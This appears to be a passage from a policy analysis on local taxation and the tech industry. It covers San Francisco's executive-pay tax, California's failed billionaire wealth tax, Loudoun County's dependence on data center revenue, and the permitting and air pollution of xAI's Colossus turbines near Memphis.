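In June 2026, public-sector unions asked voters to reverse the cut. Their Proposition D would have raised executive-tax rates above their original levels, to as much as 1.121% of a company's San Francisco receipts, and brought in $250 million to $300 million a year. The city faced a two-year deficit of more than $600 million.

Since Proposition M, the city has calculated a company's San Francisco receipts mostly from where it sells and partly from where its employees work:

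San Francisco receipts = 75% of local sales + 25% of (worldwide receipts × share of payroll in the city)

The San Francisco Controller's Office applied this formula to several invented companies, including these two:

| | Technology headquarters | National retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide receipts | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| Sales in San Francisco | $30 million | $350 million |
| Share of payroll in San Francisco | 40% | 1% |
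| Executive tax at current rates | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Executive tax under Proposition D | $28.1 million | $3.6 million |
| Tax avoided by moving every job out | $27.9 million | $1.7 million |

The technology company's taxable receipts come almost entirely from its payroll, so it could avoid 99% of the tax by moving its staff. That gives it a real incentive to move, although $28.1 million is less than 0.1% of its worldwide receipts. A company that would lose experienced engineers by moving might well stay and pay the tax.

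The estimate for the technology company also seems somewhat too high. Proposition D would have compared executive pay with the median for all employees, wherever they worked. The analysis assumes this would raise the ratio by 67% because San Francisco wages are about 40% higher than the US average. But that difference would raise the ratio by only 40%, from 350 to 490 in this example. The company would then fall into a lower bracket than estimated and owe $22.6 million, still about twelve times what it owes now.

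The retailer has a stronger complaint. Its $3.6 million bill would have been about 1% of its sales in the city. If its profit margin there were 2%, the tax would have taken half of its profit, and it would have had to raise prices, accept the lower profit or close stores. Supporters aimed the tax at overpaid executives, but it would have fallen partly on grocery shoppers. Retailers would have paid 27% of the executive tax, though they account for about 5% of the city's broader business tax base.

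Egan's model of the city economy weighs these costs against the jobs the extra public spending would create. It predicts an average net loss of 944 jobs over twenty years, a small fraction of 1% of the city's employment. The model uses industry averages, so it could understate the loss if the affected companies are more likely to leave than average. Some evidence suggests they are. Among information companies that filed city taxes in 2018, 2021, 2024 and 2025, the average share of payroll in San Francisco fell from 44% to 11%.

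Most of that fall, from 44% to 19%, had happened by 2021, before the executive tax began, and Egan lists remote work among the likely causes. The sample also leaves out every company founded after 2018, including Anthropic, so it shows older companies shifting away from the city but misses much of the AI hiring that has pushed up rents. Egan concluded that the economy was not in a downward spiral, but that raising taxes on a shrinking base made one more likely.

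### The campaign against Proposition D

The San Francisco Chamber of Commerce put a rival measure, Proposition C, on the same ballot. It would have exempted more small businesses from tax, and a clause in it would have canceled Proposition D if both passed and C received more votes. C got 35% of the vote. D got about 46%, short of the majority it needed, so the clause never took effect. C could still have hurt D by confusing voters. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who opposed both, complained about "two confusing, competing measures".

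Unions representing city workers paid for most of the campaign for D. Mission Local (2026) reported on election night that the unions and their allies had raised at least $3.3 million, against $6.6 million for opponents. A later Mission Local (2026) story gives $2.7 million and $5.8 million, so opponents had about twice as much by either count. The opponents' donors included the billionaires Chris Larsen and Michael Moritz and companies that would have owed the tax, such as Gap, DoorDash and Safeway. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave them $500,000, according to Fox Business' *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives*.

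San Francisco's elected officials did not act as a captured government would. A supermajority of the supervisors supported D, but voters rejected it. Lurie opposed it, but he had a 74% approval rating and could argue that the city's own economist shared his concern. Advertisements telling voters that their local grocery store would shut went well beyond Egan's analysis, but they exaggerated a real problem. Voters who believed a milder version of this argument could reasonably have voted no. Whether enough of them would have done so to defeat D without the advertising depends on how much campaign money can change a result.

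### What campaign money does to ballot measures

Groups decide how much to spend on a ballot measure partly according to how the contest is going, so researchers cannot tell whether spending works by checking how often the bigger spender wins. Supporters often spend most when their measure is in trouble, which makes their spending look ineffective. Older research tended to find that only spending against a measure worked. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), for example, found that business groups had little success using money to pass new laws at the ballot box but were good at blocking them.

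Thomas Stratmann's *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006) avoided the problem by comparing television markets within California. A measure that is simply unpopular should be unpopular everywhere, so if votes differ between markets with more and fewer advertisements, the advertisements are more likely to be the cause. The paper found that both sides' advertising changed votes, and that supporters' advertising was at least as effective as opponents'. De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser's *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011) used a different method on California measures from 1976 to 2004 and also found substantial effects on both sides.

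Campaign spending can therefore decide a close contest. Proposition D would have passed if about 4 in every 100 voters had switched from no to yes. That is a large shift to attribute to the opponents' two-to-one spending advantage when the mayor and the city's economist were also on the no side. Spending probably contributed to D's defeat, but voters' caution about the recovery seems at least as important.

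Candidates are different because voters know more about them and can resent their backers, as in Seattle's 2019 election. Silicon Valley donors put large sums behind candidates in California's June 2026 primary, and *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* (Hase, 2026) described the results as mixed.

### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40, on the state ballot in November 2026, was a much bigger fight. It proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of anyone with more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026. About 200 people would have owed it, many of them technology founders or investors. The healthcare workers' union SEIU-UHW sponsored the measure to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut, and estimated it would raise $100 billion.

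Voters rejected Proposition 40, California's proposed wealth tax on billionaires, by 52.8% to 47.2% after opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax*). Brin alone gave $102 million to the main opposition committee. ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026) reports that he gave it from Reno, Nevada.

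Polls showed the measure ahead for most of the year. It had 52% support in March, according to KQED's *California Voters Appear to Support a Billionaire Tax* (2026), and 54% among likely voters in a May survey by PPIC, a California research institute. In August, 48% supported it and 41% opposed it, according to NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026). The final yes vote was within a point of the August figure, while the no vote was 12 points higher. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the campaign converted few supporters and that nearly everyone who was undecided in August voted no. Undecided voters often reject a complicated measure even without much advertising, so the opposition's spending cannot be credited with all 12 points. But the spending could have decided the result with a much smaller effect, because the tax would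 have passed if fewer than 3 in every 100 voters had switched from no to yes.

The threat to leave was more concrete here than in either city. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page began cutting ties with California before the vote, while Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Someone who left after January 1 would still have owed the tax unless a court rejected the residency date, which the California Budget & Policy Center expected opponents to challenge. Leaving during 2026 therefore made sense mainly for someone who hoped a court would reject that date or who wanted to avoid any later taxes.

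*Proposition 40* (2026), from California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, predicted that the wealth tax would raise tens of billions of dollars in one-time revenue, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax from departures. If the tax had raised $30 billion, losses of that size would have taken more than thirty years to cancel out the gain. The estimate leaves out companies that founders might start elsewhere because they doubt that a "one-time" tax will stay that way. A founder whose wealth is mostly shares might also have to sell part of the company to pay. These are serious objections to the design of the tax, but they are hard to quantify and do not show that the state would have lost money.

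Opposition from political allies also mattered. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax from early on and, according to Time (2026), rejected the union's offer to withdraw it in return for a 2% version. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, which often side with Democrats, also opposed it. *The Billionaires’ Boy*, an opinion column (Meyerson, 2026), argues that Newsom helped defeat the measure by threatening groups that might have supported it. If so, those groups' positions partly reflected pressure from the governor rather than their own judgment.

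On the same day, about 59% of California voters supported Proposition 3, which makes permanent a tax on high incomes that the state has collected since 2012. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) notes that voters in Washington and Colorado also backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, in campaigns that cost far less. These results suggest that opposition money defeated Proposition 40, but taxes on income are also more familiar than taxes on wealth, and Proposition 3 only continued an existing one. The comparison cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of familiarity. With a margin this small, money is still the most likely single reason that Proposition 40 failed, because it paid for the campaign that brought every other argument to voters.

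The same donors also paid to prevent another attempt at the tax. In February they had begun funding rival initiatives that would nullify it, according to Bloomberg's *Brin Backs New Efforts Against California Billionaire Tax* (2026). One of these, Proposition 42, narrowly passed and bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Billionaires supplied $159 million for it, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The campaign's advertisements presented the measure as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, although Proposition 40 would generally have exempted both.

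Many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. Proposition 42 stops them from passing a better-written tax on wealth, because only another statewide vote can undo the proposition. SEIU-UHW has promised to try again in 2028.

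## Loudoun County, Virginia, and a budget that depends on data centers

Loudoun County, a suburb of Washington, D.C., gets much of its revenue from taxing computers, whereas Seattle and San Francisco tax payrolls and sales, which companies can shift to another city. The county has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, with more than 250, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) traces the cluster to the 1990s, when America Online and other internet companies settled along a fiber-optic network there. By spring 2026, the county had 53 million square feet of data centers and another 44 million under development, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

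The revenue has paid for schools and tax cuts. When county supervisors vote on a data center, their decision also affects how much money they will have for future budgets.

### How the county taxes computers

Virginia counties tax business equipment as well as land and buildings. Each year a company reports the equipment it had in Loudoun on January 1, and the county taxes a percentage of the original cost, including shipping and installation, as Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1* explains. The rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. So:

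yearly tax = original cost × taxable percentage for the equipment's age × 4.15%

The percentages below took effect in 2026 and come from *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*, a guide by the tax consultancy DMA. The tax is for a hypothetical data center whose computers cost $100 million.

| Tax year after purchase | Taxable percentage | Tax on computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $2.49 million |
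| 2 | 45% | $1.87 million |
| 3 | 30% | $1.25 million |
| 4 | 15% | $0.62 million |
| 5 | 10% | $0.42 million |
| 6, if the company has replaced them at the same cost | 60% | $2.49 million |
| 6, if it has kept the old ones | 5% | $0.21 million |

The computers bring in $6.64 million over five years. The land and building bring in a steadier sum, which depends on their assessed value. *Do Data Centers Increase Your Taxes?*, from the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, uses $600 per square foot for Loudoun. If the county values the data center at that figure and it covers 250,000 square feet, it is worth $150 million and yields about $1.2 million a year at the real estate tax rate of $0.805 per $100.

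Marketplace reports that because data centers lose value, the county has had to keep approving new ones to maintain its revenue. But the county needs new data centers more to increase its revenue than to maintain it. Five facilities like the hypothetical one, each replacing its computers in a different year, would together pay $6.64 million in computer tax every year without any new construction. Constant revenue would not have supported the county's recent spending, however. *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a presentation by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, reports that the budgets of county departments grew by an average of 10% a year between fiscal 2023 and 2027.

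A more serious threat to the level of revenue is that companies may keep their computers longer, which could cost Loudoun a lot of money even if no company left. Five years is still the rule of thumb for replacement, but more companies are moving to a longer cycle, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). If the invented data center replaced its computers every seven years, its average computer tax would fall from $1.33 million a year to $1.01 million, a drop of 24%.

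### How much of the budget comes from data centers

Loudoun expects about $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). The county's whole budget, including schools, is $5.4 billion. In fiscal 2018, the tax on business computers brought in $195.2 million, $40 million more than the county had budgeted, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* (2019).

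Estimates of the industry's share vary because they cover different years and use different totals. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which audits programs for the state legislature, put it at 31% of local revenue in fiscal 2023. In *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025), Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, gave 38% of the general fund, which pays for most day-to-day services. Loudoun Coalition calculates 45% of local taxes for fiscal 2027, and 69% of that year's increase in taxes. The 69% best measures how hard it would be to stop approving data centers, because other taxpayers would have to make up that share of the increase for spending to keep growing at the same pace.

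Around 2021, county staff warned of "over-reliance" on revenue from data centers, according to an article that NetChoice, a technology trade group, reposted. The staff suggested lowering the tax rate or spending some of the money on one-time needs.

The county set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund a few years ago, and most of the money in it will come from data center taxes. Robert Wertz, who assesses the county's taxes, told Marketplace that the fund is for "blips" caused by wrong estimates. Such a fund could cover a shortfall from a bad forecast but probably not a lasting decline in revenue.

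Spending on construction gives the county more protection if revenue falls, because supervisors can postpone a road more easily than they can lay off teachers. The county's plan for fiscal 2027 to 2032 uses $1.25 billion from current taxes for building projects, up from $903 million in the plan that began two years earlier. Loudoun Coalition describes this as using "excess" data center taxes instead of new debt.

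### Schools and lower tax rates

SWVA Today reports that the county has used data center money to build 32 schools and to help buy the estate of former president James Monroe for a proposed state park. The fiscal 2027 budget gave the schools the full $105 million increase they requested, bringing their operating budget to $2.1 billion.

Loudoun also cut its real estate tax rate by 30%, from $1.145 per $100 in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025. The lower rate saves $2,380 a year on a $700,000 house. But most houses have gained value since 2016, and the owner of one that gained 42% would owe the same tax as before. In 2026 the rate stayed the same, but the average homeowner's bill rose by about $141. Data centers have therefore done more to prevent tax increases than to lower tax bills.

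Data centers also cost the county little to serve. Loudoun calculates that they pay more than $26 in tax for every dollar of services they use, a figure repeated by the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes. JLARC agrees that data centers place few direct demands on roads and schools because they employ so few people. But the ratio includes only the revenue and spending in the county's own accounts.

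### Noise, power lines and electricity bills

About a third of Virginia's data centers are near homes. JLARC found that they emit a constant low-frequency noise, which rarely breaks local noise limits because those limits target loud, short disturbances such as parties. Some neighbors say the noise affects their well-being, though most data centers draw no complaints. The maximum civil fine for breaking a noise ordinance is $500, so a county that wants quieter data centers has to put sound limits in its zoning rules.

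The cluster also needs transmission lines and substations. Laura TeKrony, a Loudoun supervisor, told SWVA Today that Dominion Energy, the main local utility, wants 30 more substations, and she asked where they would go. Where the grid cannot supply enough power, companies have begun generating their own. The county Democratic committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* describes this on-site generation as a growing source of local air pollution. JLARC found in 2024 that the industry's diesel generators contributed little pollution, but those were backup generators that rarely run.

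The effect on land prices is harder to document. Rizer's presentation put the assessed value per square foot of data centers at three times that of the next most valuable use. Data center developers can therefore outbid people who want to build homes, which probably makes land more expensive, but the comparison doesn't show how much this adds to the price of a house. The county put $29 million into its housing fund for fiscal 2027, equal to about 2% of what it collects from data centers.

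Any effect on electricity bills reaches people far beyond Loudoun. In 2024, JLARC found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service, but that the new power plants and lines they required would raise costs for everyone. It estimated that a typical Dominion household would pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a brief from George Mason University's research center GMU CARE, gives a range of $7 to $23 for 2030. Rizer says numerous studies have found no effect on homeowners' bills. But the electric cooperative that serves the heart of the cluster raised its rates three times in just over a year to cover the rising cost of power capacity.

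State regulators have since created a separate rate class for the largest users. These users must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation capacity, whether or not they use it. This should protect households from paying for lines to data centers that never open. It does less to limit the price of electricity, which rises for everyone when demand outpaces supply.

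An extra $37 a month is $444 a year. A Loudoun homeowner gets a lower tax rate in return, but a Dominion customer in Richmond would pay the higher bill without benefiting from Loudoun's property tax revenue.

### Fifty jobs per building and a $1.9 billion exemption

A typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers. Construction employs about 1,500 people on site at its peak but lasts only 12 to 18 months. JLARC attributes 74,000 jobs across Virginia to the industry, including those at suppliers and in shops where workers spend their pay. Of these, 59,000 depend on construction, so most would disappear if building stopped, even if every existing data center stayed open.

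Virginia has subsidized this growth since 2010 by exempting large data centers from sales tax on computers and other equipment. To qualify, a company must normally invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption saved companies $929 million in fiscal 2023 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. The companies that used it reported 9,395 jobs in 2025, so the exemption cost about $207,000 per job that year, roughly twice what such a job pays. That figure overstates the cost of a job because the state also gets construction work and tax revenue.

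Two official calculations of that return differ mainly in whose revenue they count. JLARC found that the state gets back 48 cents for each dollar of the exemption, while the Department of Taxation found that state and local revenue together is 1.7 times the cost. The department expects investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 to bring in $5.35 billion over five years, of which $3.63 billion is local tax. The state's $1.72 billion is about half of the $3.23 billion that the exemption cost, so the state loses money while counties like Loudoun gain.

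Whether Virginia as a whole gains from the exemption depends on how much of the investment would have come without it. The department assumes only 10%, based on a 2019 JLARC review. Without the exemption, the companies that would have come anyway would have paid their share of both the $5.35 billion and the $3.23 billion, in proportion to their investment. At 10%, they would have paid $0.86 billion, far less than the $2.11 billion that state and local governments now gain after subtracting the exemption's cost. At 25%, they would have paid $2.14 billion, slightly more than governments gain now, so the exemption would bring in no additional revenue.

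JLARC says nobody can determine precisely how much the exemption influences companies. Every neighboring state offers one, and the major markets without one, in California and northern New Jersey, are fairly small. But Northern Virginia also offers a fiber network and nearby customers, which matter a great deal for some kinds of data center. A quarter of the investment could well have come without the exemption, so the ratio of 1.7 is weak evidence that the exemption pays for itself.

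In 2026 the state Senate tried to repeal the exemption. Rizer objected that Virginia had promised to keep it until 2035. State senator Creigh Deeds, who thought localities that wanted data centers should pay for the incentives themselves, replied, "What do you expect someone from Loudoun County to say?" The industry privately offered up to $1.1 billion over two years for a five-year extension, but the Senate's finance chair, Louise Lucas, refused.

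The final budget kept the exemption and added a two-year tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity. The state must refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, so the tax recovers less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* reports that some of the money goes to other places, including Arlington and Alexandria.

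### The end of automatic approval

Until 2025, a data center in Loudoun that met the zoning rules for its site could win approval "by right", without a vote by the elected supervisors. *Data Centers in Loudoun*, a guide by the conservation group Piedmont Environmental Council, describes a two-part review that the county began in 2024. The first part ended in March 2025, when the supervisors voted 7–2 to require a special exception for every new data center, which lets them refuse a project or attach conditions to it. The second part, on performance standards, was still under way in 2026.

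The new rule exempted projects whose applications were filed before February 12, 2025. On September 1, 2026, the supervisors considered ending that exemption for 23 projects but delayed the vote (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*).

### Lenient about land, strict about tax

Dependence on data centers seems to have made Loudoun slow to restrict building, but it has not led the county to offer the industry low taxes. Other Virginia counties have cut their computer tax rates to attract data centers. JLARC calculated that the same $150 million of equipment would bring in $10.8 million over five years in one county and only $0.4 million in another. Loudoun has kept its rate at $4.15, and its new schedule raises the five-year tax on a set of computers by almost 7%.

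Neighboring Prince William County's experience suggests that companies have little leverage over tax rates once they have built data centers. The county once taxed their computers at $1.25 per $100, a rate that its *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) calls favorable. It later raised the rate to $3.70 and then $4.15, and still expected further investment and growing revenue, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). In April 2026, the county raised it to $4.50 as part of a deal to restore school funding, according to WTOP News' *Prince William supervisors vote to restore full funding to county schools* (2026). The tax brings in over $550 million from data centers, in a county with a budget of just over $2 billion. Companies regain some leverage whenever they decide whether to buy new computers for a finished building.

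On land use, Loudoun looks more lenient. JLARC blames poor planning and zoning for data centers being built near homes in Virginia, and says elected officials sometimes made matters worse by granting exceptions. If Loudoun adopted automatic approval before the revenue arrived, the revenue cannot explain that decision. It could explain why the county waited until 2024 to begin reviewing the rule, several years after its own staff had warned about dependence. But many residents liked the lower tax rates, and supervisors who served those residents would also have waited. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires evidence that companies caused the delay, and the record described here contains none.

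The stricter rules of 2025 are only modest evidence that wealth gave the county the means to refuse data centers. The supervisors adopted them when little suitable land was left. "We're about done," Rizer said in 2026. With 44 million square feet already under development, restricting new applications would not reduce revenue for years. Ending the protection for the 23 older projects would be stronger evidence, because it could cost the county money fairly soon. The delay in ending it may reflect concern about the budget, but supervisors could also fear lawsuits from developers who had relied on the old rules.

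In July 2026, Prince William County's supervisors voted unanimously against a plan change for a data center site of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). A county can evidently collect a lot of revenue from data centers and still refuse a very large one, at least when residents object strongly enough, as they did in many places that year.

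Some Loudoun residents say they would pay higher taxes to stop data center construction. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher, told Marketplace she would accept up to $1,500 more a year in property tax. Loudoun can afford to stop adding data centers, but it could not easily do without the existing ones. Replacing $1.3 billion in revenue at $1,500 per household would take about 870,000 households, several times as many as the county has.

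### What windfalls did to Brazilian municipalities

A broader worry is that governments become less accountable when they get a lot of money from sources other than their residents. Some people now make this argument about AI and national governments. Brazil has provided good tests of it because some municipalities received large sums for reasons that had little to do with how well officials governed.

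In *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) compared Brazilian municipalities with different amounts of oil output. Those with more oil had higher revenue, mainly from royalties paid by the oil company Petrobras, and reported spending more on public services. But household surveys and administrative records showed that infrastructure, public services, social transfers and household incomes had risen less than the reported spending implied, if at all. In an earlier version of the paper, Caselli and Michaels used news stories and federal police data to look for the missing money, and found more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors where oil output was very large.

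Oil regions may differ from other places in ways that also affect corruption. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, avoided this problem by studying federal transfers, which increase when a municipality's population passes certain thresholds. A town of 10,200 people might receive a third more than an otherwise similar town of 10,100. If towns just above the threshold have more corruption, the extra money is the most likely cause. Brollo and colleagues found that larger transfers increased observed corruption, and that candidates for mayor in towns receiving them had less education on average.

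Their explanation is that a mayor with more money can steal some of it and still provide what voters expect, and that the chance to steal more attracts candidates with worse prospects outside politics. The estimates apply most directly to towns near the thresholds, and education is only a rough measure of a candidate's quality.

This mechanism should be weaker in Loudoun. Voters and businesses other than data centers still pay more than half of local taxes, and supervisors set the tax rates in public every year, so homeowners have a reason to notice waste. New schools and lower tax rates are also visible benefits, which were hard to find in Brazil's oil towns. Brollo and colleagues called Brazilian municipalities "a fragile institutional environment", as quoted in José Roberto Afonso's *Windfall of Resources*, whereas Loudoun has professional budget staff and a state commission audits the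 data center industry. These differences don't prove that the county spends well. A fair test would compare what Loudoun and similar counties with few data centers get for each dollar, for example by looking at the cost of a new school.

Loudoun's supervisors also face a temptation to approve more data centers, because each one increases the county's revenue. Brazilian mayors could not increase their transfers by doing a company a favor, because the payments were based on population. The danger in Loudoun is less that officials will steal the money than that they will let the data center industry decide what the county builds.

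## How xAI's data center came to Memphis

Loudoun County's supervisors had time to change the rules because data centers arrived there over decades, but Memphis, Tennessee, had only months. In June 2024 the city learned that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was turning an old factory there into Colossus, a very large data center for training its chatbot, Grok. Colossus was running by autumn. xAI wanted more electricity than the grid could quickly supply, so it brought in gas turbines, first in Memphis and then just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026.

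### Who knew about Colossus, and when

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, did most of the work of attracting xAI. Officials at Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, heard about the project early and signed nondisclosure agreements, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). The announcement, made at a press conference called with little notice, surprised members of the city council and environmental agencies.

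Secrecy only partly explains why nobody examined the project first. Radio Free's *Inside the Memphis Chamber of Commerce’s push for Elon Musk’s xAI* (2025), a repost of a ProPublica investigation, points out that the factory already had industrial zoning, so residents had no rezoning to oppose. According to ProPublica, xAI also didn't ask for tax incentives, which elected officials would have had to review. This saved public money, but it also meant the project didn't need a vote.

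The decisions that did come before a public body mostly came late or concerned something other than the data center itself:

| Decision | Who made it | Public vote |
|---|---|---|
| Location of Colossus, announced June 2024 | xAI, working with the chamber and MLGW | None |
| Large power supply, November 2024 | Board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility | Yes, with the data center already running |
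| Sale of 13 acres for a water-recycling plant, 2025 | City council | Yes |
| Permit for 15 turbines in Memphis, July 2025 | County health department | None, but there was a hearing |
| Temporary turbines in Southaven, July 2025 | Mississippi's environmental regulator, by letter | None |
| Permit for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, March 2026 | Mississippi's permit board | Yes |

Environmental groups complained that the power deal had bypassed MLGW's board and the council and would leave ordinary customers subsidizing xAI, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Say xAI Deal Sidestepped MLGW Board, Memphis City Council*. MLGW answered in a 2024 fact sheet that regulation and law determine how a public utility must provide service. In return for the TVA board's approval, xAI agreed to install batteries and to cut its demand within 30 minutes when TVA asked, according to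 Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024).

The council's one real decision was on the land sale, and it was willing to question the company. Its skepticism stalled the sale in February 2025, and it approved the sale only on a later attempt, as Hardiman reported in *City Council approves land sale to xAI*. But by then a refusal would have stopped only the recycling plant, which many critics of the data center wanted built.

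### The Memphis turbines

xAI ran turbines beside Colossus for about a year without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents residents, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in spring 2025. That April the county health department held a hearing on the company's application for a permit. An xAI executive, Brent Mayo, read a statement promising to meet the highest emissions standards and left before residents spoke, according to Route Fifty's *Inside the Memphis Chamber of Commerce’s push for Elon Musk’s xAI* (2025). The chamber, meanwhile, sent out a mailer that ProPublica found gave incorrect information about how the government was monitoring the site.

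In July the county allowed 15 turbines, on condition that they use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to break down nitrogen oxides. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The NAACP and a local group appealed. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online compilation. The board therefore did not rule on whether the permit was sound.

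Southwest Memphis had polluted air long before xAI came. Jia and Foran (2013) sampled the air there between 2008 and 2010 and estimated a cancer risk about four times the national average, based on pollutant levels rather than cancer cases. That risk explains why residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood near Colossus, objected to any new source of pollution. In June 2025 the city paid for two days of air tests, which found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured. The tests did not cover ozone, and two days of results are weak evidence about pollution from a plant that runs all year.

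### What Memphis was promised

Mayor Paul Young supported the project mainly for its property taxes. The city expected about $12 million in the first year, or roughly $20 per resident, and set aside a quarter of its xAI revenue for neighborhoods within five miles of the site. That is a reasonable argument for a city that has struggled to attract investment, and xAI got no tax break. The chamber emphasized the companies that might follow. Its policy officer, Bobby White, told WREG, a local television station, that the "indirect jobs" would be a major change for Memphis. Such jobs are hard to verify, and a typical Virginia data center employs only about 50 people, which suggests that few of them will be at the site itself.

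The most concrete benefit is the recycling plant, which would clean wastewater for industrial use. According to MLGW's *xAI FAQ*, it would save up to 10 million gallons a day from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. xAI broke ground on the $80 million plant in August 2025, about a year after the data center began operating.

KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, told NPR that xAI had treated residents as "not even valuable enough to have a conversation with." Tax revenue does not address this complaint, because residents never had a chance to say what they would accept in exchange for the pollution.

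### Why Mississippi required no permit

xAI built a second data center, Colossus 2, in the Memphis neighborhood of Whitehaven, but put its power plant about a mile away in Southaven. On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI by letter that its turbines would count as "mobile sources" and need no air permit, as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. The first turbines arrived three days later.

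The fleet then grew much faster than the public knew. In July 2026, regulators' emails showed 59 turbines without permits, twice as many as the company had admitted (Stanciuc, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, 2026). Later that month, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) listed 69 turbines, only 14 of which had SCR. The first had arrived on August 1, 2025, and the last was due to retire on July 14, 2027. Nearly every turbine would therefore be temporary, but the site would have had a large power plant for almost two years.

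Construction delays had held up the 41 permanent turbines, so the order let 13 of the 14 cleaner machines stay past their original deadline. It also barred new temporary turbines and required regular reports. In return, the state agreed that xAI had not violated Mississippi's permitting rules. The NAACP had sued over those alleged violations three months earlier.

The twelve-month limit also weakens the case for pollution controls. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, calculated that SCR on a new turbine prevents health damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but only 18% of its cost over one year at one site. If Mississippi counted only damage to its own residents, SCR would not pay for itself even over 30 years, because most of the pollution drifts out of the state. The turbines can work at other sites for decades, but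 a regulator who assesses each temporary stay separately will not find SCR worthwhile.

### How much pollution, and who breathes it

The nearest official monitors for nitrogen dioxide are at least 25 kilometers away, too far to measure the turbines' effect, so two research teams used a satellite that measures the gas every daylight hour. Qiang and colleagues compared April to July 2026 with the same hours and days in the previous two years. Nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines had risen by about half relative to the surrounding area. This was the most unusual increase since 2020 across 656 urban locations. The increase extended downwind and grew as turbines arrived. Two nearby TVA power plants emitted far too little to explain it.

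About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, so they cannot vote for the officials who control Mississippi's regulator. About 76% are Black and 27% are poor, compared with 52% and 18% in the county that contains Memphis.

The two teams agree that the turbines caused the increase but differ by a factor of four on how much they emit:

| | Nitrogen oxides per hour |
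|---|---|
| Limit for the 41 permanent turbines | 47 kg |
| Qiang and colleagues, April to July 2026 | 216 kg |
| Gauld and colleagues, average after February 2026 | 870 kg |

Qiang and colleagues calculated the turbines' expected emissions from the turbine models and running time. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated emissions from the satellite's images of the plume. Their method first gave 489 kg, which they multiplied by 1.78 because the method had underestimated emissions by that factor at seven power plants with known emissions. The correction is sensible, but it may be less accurate for a city like Memphis because those plants stood in areas with little other pollution.

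The higher figure also implies that turbines without SCR emit at least 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour, even if they ran constantly at full power. Tests of two similar turbines elsewhere found less than 0.4 kg. Records of gas deliveries to the site point to between 181 and 309 kg an hour, if the turbines perform as they did in tests. The lower estimate looks more plausible, unless these turbines are running much dirtier than they should. Measurements at the exhaust stacks would show which estimate is right, but the state's order requires emissions tests only for the 14 turbines with SCR. Under either estimate, emissions are several times what the permanent plant may release.

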